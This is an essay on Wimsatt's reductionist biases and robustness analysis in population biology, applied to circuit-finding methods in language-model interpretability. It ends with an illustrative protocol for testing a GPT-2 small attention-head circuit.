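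Some people in both fields show entificational anchoring in how they talk about genes and features. In language models, the experiments on seeds and absorption count against it. Those experiments already support the case for descriptive localization, so counting them again would overstate the evidence. Extra-perspectival blindness has the least support, since Wimsatt's clearest example comes from psychology and no experiment on language models has tested for it.

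## Checks that expose the biases, and where the two sciences differ

Wimsatt wants reductionists to keep their methods but check the results. The main checks are redrawing the system's boundary, modelling the system at neighbouring levels, and testing whether several independent methods give the same result. Each check varies something the original study held fixed.

### Redrawing the boundary

To shift a boundary, a researcher lists the things outside the system and what the study assumes about each. The researcher then moves one of them inside, repeats the analysis and compares the two results.

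A standard model of predators and prey shows how much the answer can change. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives the equations as

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P is the number of predators. The prey would grow at rate r if nothing ate them, and the predators die at rate m. The constant a describes how easily predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators each catch produces. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, around averages of m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the averages are 500 prey and 100 predators.

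Suppose a pesticide that kills both species lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. An ecologist who draws the boundary around the prey, and treats the 100 predators as a fixed part of the environment, calculates that the prey's growth rate (r − aP) falls from 0 to −0.2, so the pesticide seems to wipe out the prey. If the ecologist includes the predators in the system, the averages become 700 prey and 80 predators, so spraying leaves more prey than before.

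Wimsatt also says that an explanation should extend outward far enough to include every relevant part of the mechanism, and downward only to the lowest level at which it needs to describe parts. To explain how an operon controls its genes, a biologist has to describe the molecule that binds to the DNA and switches them off, but not the electron orbitals that make the bond possible. Different questions about the same part may need different boundaries.

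Researchers don't know in advance which parts are relevant, so they have to keep moving the boundary of the system they study outward until the answer stops changing. A stable answer is good evidence that they have included the relevant parts, but it doesn't guarantee this, because something still outside the boundary might matter.

### One level up and one level down

Wimsatt's check on perceptual focus is to model a process at the level of interest, one level above and one level below, and ask whether the first model's assumptions still make sense. The migrant pool, for example, looks like a harmless simplification in a model of genes but not in a model of groups. Wimsatt describes one of the standard assumptions as equivalent to assuming that groups did not exist, and a modeller who had also modelled the process at the group level would almost certainly have noticed this.

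For a circuit of attention heads, the level below is the features or neurons that the heads read and write, and the level above is the model's text. A researcher explaining the heads may assume that each head does the same job on every prompt, and can test this by looking at the features. The researcher may also assume that the choice between two names decides what the model writes, and can test that by letting the model write.

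### Robustness analysis

Every model in population biology contains false simplifications, and a modeller often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed building several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to the same result, which Levins calls a robust theorem, that result is less likely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

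Levins's example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. Three models supported it. One had a few distinct environments and another a continuous range, and both ignored genetics and calculated the best outcome for the population. The third followed a single gene with two alleles.

Weisberg does the same with the pesticide. Replacing r in the first equation with r(1 − V/K) adds a limit, K, on how many prey the habitat can support. The regular, endless cycles disappear, so they were an artefact of the simpler model. The pesticide's effect remains. With K = 2,000, the prey still rise from 500 to 700, and the predators fall from 75 to 52. The prey also gain relative to the predators in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat.

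Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* extends the idea from models to experiments, instruments and the senses, and describes it as a procedure with four steps:

1. Analyse several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across them.
3. Determine how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any disagreements.

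The reason for doing this is simple probability. If a conclusion depends on a chain of three steps, and each step has a 20% chance of being wrong, all three are right only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, they are all wrong only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time.

### When agreement proves nothing

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993) that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. In Weisberg's account of their argument, if several models all imply a result R and at least one of the models is true, then R is true. But if all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement gives no reason to believe R. Modellers are nearly always in the second position, because they know that their models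 are idealised.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model has a core, C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part, V, which the modeller adds for convenience. The model as a whole is usually neither simply true nor simply false. If C implies a result, R, when combined with every admissible V, then C implies R by itself. Modellers can rarely try every alternative, but the wider the range they cover, the more confident they can be that R follows from C. Evidence for C itself has to come from observation.

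This is a good answer to the charge that robustness analysis tries to replace observation, but it means accepting that agreement cannot reveal a false assumption in the core. Weisberg similarly says that robustness analysis does not itself confirm anything, though it identifies theorems that are likely to be true. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* goes a little further and defends robustness analysis as close to confirmation in evolutionary genetics.

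In practice, an assumption can become part of the core, C, without anyone intending it. Wimsatt calls the result pseudorobustness, and the main example is the twelve models of group selection. A modeller who adopts a migrant pool to simplify the algebra thinks of it as part of V, the assumptions that vary between models. But if nobody tries the alternative, it acts as part of C, and a conclusion that depends on it looks robust. The models' assumptions were not all identical, but this helped little because replacing one common assumption with another left the error in the same direction.

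The calculation also fails if the methods share an assumption. Suppose again that three methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but that half of this risk comes from one shared assumption. The chance that all three are wrong is then about 10% instead of 0.8%, and adding more methods that share the assumption cannot bring it below 10%.

### Circuit methods with a common core

When two methods find the same circuit, how much this confirms the finding depends on what the methods share. They often use the same prompts, alter them in the same way, and use the same measure of success.

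If both methods use the same templates, both can find heads that matter only for those templates. Fast methods such as EAP-IG and RelP can also all miss the same component, because they score each component in proportion to how much its activation changes between the original and the altered prompt. Suppose a component detects that a name should come next. If both prompts call for a name, its activation may be identical on both. Every such method then gives it a score of zero, even if the model would do much worse without it.

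The measure of success can hide the same component. If the component adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", it has no direct effect on the difference between them. Methods that score components by that difference will all give it a score of zero, although it may be why the model doesn't continue with "the".

In both cases the methods underrate a component and overrate the circuit that leaves it out. To rule this out, at least one method has to use different prompts, another a different alteration, and another a different measure. Even without this variety, disagreement can show that at least one of the circuits depends on details of the method, as when Li and Subramani's two methods selected largely different components despite sharing most of their assumptions.

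### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Circuit researchers often judge an explanation by how well it fits the model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such criteria pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough that they could list the candidates.

Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first", and output 1 if it finds either. These methods reach the same answers through different intermediate steps, so they are rival accounts of how the network works.

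One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 made no errors. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

A single neuron can have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will call it an "or" gate, and someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an "and" gate. The two labels can lead to different accounts of what the later neurons do.

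The opposite strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. This test is stricter than fitting the output, because swapping in the neurons' activations from another input must change the network's output just as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Together the two strategies produced 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other.

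As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had just one interpreted circuit. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so it could count a perfect circuit and the same circuit with an unnecessary neuron separately. The XOR task also has only four basic inputs, so testing on them rules out few explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to use its parts for far more than that. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large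 models needs to show why, especially since it grew with network size in their experiments.

When a check relies on fit alone, a low faithfulness score can eliminate a circuit, but a high score can't show that the circuit is the only candidate. Raising the threshold doesn't help when 85 circuits have perfect scores. Choosing the smallest doesn't settle the question either, since a circuit with one neuron fewer is not obviously closer to the truth. Finding one perfect circuit therefore doesn't justify saying that the network computes XOR in those particular neurons, because other circuits fit equally well.

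To choose between two explanations, a researcher needs an input or an intervention for which their predictions differ. If no test of practical interest separates them, either will do for prediction and control, which Méloux and colleagues consider a reasonable stance. For researchers who want more, they suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. This would directly counter the habit of neglecting whatever lies outside the circuit.

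### What a network allows that an organism does not

Which checks are practical depends on what the researcher is studying. A biologist has to raise more animals to vary a gene's surroundings, whereas an interpretability researcher can do the equivalent by running the model again.

A network can also serve as its own control. The same parameters and prompt produce the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a researcher can compare an ablated run with an intact run of the same network. A biologist has to compare a knockout mouse with a different mouse. Ablating part of a network also does no lasting damage, and the researcher can record every activation in both runs.

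These advantages matter most for testing combinations. The attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Removing each pair on 100 prompts takes about a million runs, which is feasible for such a small model. An animal with 20,000 genes has about 200 million gene pairs, and a biologist would have to breed a separate strain to test each one.

Biologists have their own advantage, because their organisms have natural habitats. To learn which temperatures matter for a fruit fly, a biologist can measure the temperatures where fruit flies live. Language models have no comparable natural population of prompts. The training text is one candidate, but people ask chatbots for things that look little like it, their requests change over time, and some users deliberately write prompts unlike any before.

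No single average score is therefore the correct one. If a circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 on active sentences and 0.3 on passive ones, its average is 0.84 when 90% of the prompts are active, 0.6 when half are, and 0.36 when 10% are. Lewontin's objection to dividing up variance applies here too, because the result depends on a mix that somebody chose. Researchers can also use his alternative and report the score for each kind of prompt separately, as a norm of reaction gives a genotype's phenotype in each environment.

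Experiments on language models are quick and easy to repeat, which makes several biases easier to correct than in biology. Researchers can relax environmental control by changing the prompts, and they can undo focused observation by returning to the saved activations. They can test for one-to-one mapping by removing components together, and for articulation-of-parts coherence by running the reassembled model. Damage from the experiment is only partly easier to handle. An ablated model cannot adapt over weeks as a growing animal can, but later layers may compensate within the same run, and the ablation may still produce activations that never occur naturally.

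Locality of testing remains a problem because nobody knows how different from the original prompts the test prompts need to be. Researchers also vary only the conditions they think of, just as the three mouse laboratories matched only those they had thought of. If researchers have neglected the training data, varying it means training another model, which is expensive.

The biases that affect the choice of question are no easier to correct in a network than in an organism. A researcher who believes that features are the only real parts of a model, or who picks problems to suit a favourite tool, can run many experiments without testing that belief or questioning that choice. Descriptive localization is an intermediate case. Checking a feature's label against new texts takes little effort, but somebody has to suspect that the label depends on the original texts.

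### A protocol for one circuit

Suppose someone claims that when a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, GPT-2 small completes it using the familiar circuit of 26 attention heads, which discard the repeated name and output the other. The following protocol, which is an illustration and not a published procedure, applies the checks to this claim in turn.

| Step | Bias it would expose | Result that would count against the claim |
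|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the circuit separately on active sentences, passive sentences, sentences with three people, and sentences from novels | Environmental control, abstractive reification | On one kind of sentence, it scores well below a circuit found on that kind |
| 2. Change the altered prompts, the replacement values and the measure of success, one at a time | Descriptive localization, since the score may belong to the test as much as to the circuit | An equally reasonable choice makes the score collapse |
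| 3. Stop holding everything outside the circuit at its average, and let one outside component at a time respond to the prompt | Contextual simplification, modelling localization | An outside component turns out to control much of the choice of name |
| 4. Examine the features inside the heads, and let the model continue the sentence with any word it likes | Entificational anchoring, perceptual focus | The heads work differently on different prompts, or the model often writes neither name |
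| 5. Remove the circuit during unrelated tasks, and remove random sets of heads of the same size during this one | Deficit reification, damage from the experiment | The unrelated tasks suffer as much, or the random sets do as much harm |
| 6. Remove the circuit together with heads that might replace it | One-to-one mapping | Joint removal does much more harm than the separate removals add up to |
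| 7. Search for a rival circuit that shares few heads with this one | One-to-one mapping | The rival does as well on steps 1 to 6 |
| 8. Try to predict the model's mistakes from the circuit, and from a simple rule that uses only the text | Tool-binding | The simple rule predicts them as well |

The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference counts. For the first step, this means repeating the search several times on the original kind of sentence to see how much the score varies by chance. If it varies by about 0.05, a drop from 0.85 to 0.80 on passive sentences could be chance, but a drop to 0.50 counts as a failure, provided that a circuit found on passive sentences scores much higher.

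Existing results bear on the fourth step. The model is much better at choosing between the two names than at completing the sentence, so "completes" is too strong, and the claim should say that the heads choose between the names.

The researcher can handle most failures by narrowing the claim. If the circuit fails on sentences with three people, the researcher can restrict the claim to sentences with two. If removing the circuit harms unrelated tasks just as much, its heads may still be necessary, but the researcher can no longer call them a circuit for this task. A rival circuit that survives every step is harder to deal with. Until someone finds a prompt or an intervention on which the two circuits give different results, the researcher can say that the 26 heads are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but not that they are how the model produces it.
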